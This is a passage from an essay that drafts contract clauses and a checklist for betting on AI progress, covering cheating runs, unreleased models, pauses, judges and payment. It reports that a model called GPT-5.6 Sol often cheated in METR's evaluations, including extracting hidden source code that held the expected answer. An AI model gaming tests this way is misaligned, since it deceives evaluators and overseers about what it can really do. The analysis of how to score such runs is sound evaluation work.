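> Clause 5. A run is a failure if the system exploited a fault in the test, read hidden answers or broke an instruction to get its result. An unexpected strategy that the rules allow is a success. The organisation that ran the test decides first, and either party may appeal to the judges.

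In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
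| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If two people had bet on whether Sol would reach 16 hours, the sceptic would have won under the first treatment and the believer under the other two. METR considers none of the figures robust.

Clause 5 follows METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. But excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and counting them as successes would reward the believer for faults in the test. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to fix the harness in advance.

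### Secret models and pauses

> Clause 6. An unreleased model counts if the source of record has tested it, but not on the basis of the developer's own score. If safety concerns or government orders stop training of the strongest models at two of the three leading developers at once for more than 90 days, the remaining deadlines move later by the length of the stop. After a year, either party may cancel the remaining bets. The leading developers are those with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index when the stop begins.

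The believer carries the risk that a company will shelve a capable model before outsiders test it, because the alternative is to accept the company's claim, which the sceptic can't check.

A commenter who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet proposed cancelling it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before releasing GPT-4 counted, and the commenter wasn't sure. Clause 6 avoids that argument by specifying the number of days and companies. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were far too short to move a deadline.

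### Judges and payment

> Clause 7. Each party names a judge, and those two name a third. No judge may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. If wording is unclear, the judges choose the reading that best tests for a stall as clause 1 defines it. They may not change a threshold or extend a deadline except under clause 6. They decide by majority within 60 days, and the parties share the cost equally.
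>
> Clause 8. Each party keeps their own stake until a decision, and the loser pays within 30 days. All amounts rise with US consumer prices from December 2026.

Marcus and Brundage gave their judges much broader discretion, which suits questions such as whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar. Most thresholds in this contract are numbers, so the judges mainly deal with faults, cheating and hand-written code. Removing all discretion would be a mistake, because someone could then foresee events correctly but lose on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction-market traders have a rude word for people this happens to.

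The parties should test the draft on past cases before they sign, including GPT-5.5's fake rendering, Astra's card and Sol's hidden source code. If they disagree about who would have won, they need to rewrite the clause. Even careful people make mistakes, and Barnett admitted that he had carelessly used 2022 dollars in his own bet's inflation adjustment.

Escrow would rule out a bet on event C, because three years of lost returns at 5% a year come to 15.8%, more than the 14-point gap between the parties' probabilities.

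### A checklist for someone else's bet

- At what probability does each side break even, and would the loser really lose money?
- How likely would the event be if the method stalled? If the answer is "almost as likely", the winner has shown very little about the method.
- Which version of the test applies, who publishes the result, and when will the parties read it?
- How much money, time and outside software may the system use?
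- Does a system with hand-written parts count, and who has to prove what is inside it?
- How will the judges treat cheating, leaked answers and faulty tasks?
- Could a pause, a secret model or a missing test decide the bet?
- Who are the judges, and do they gain from either answer?
- What would people still disagree about after the event had happened?
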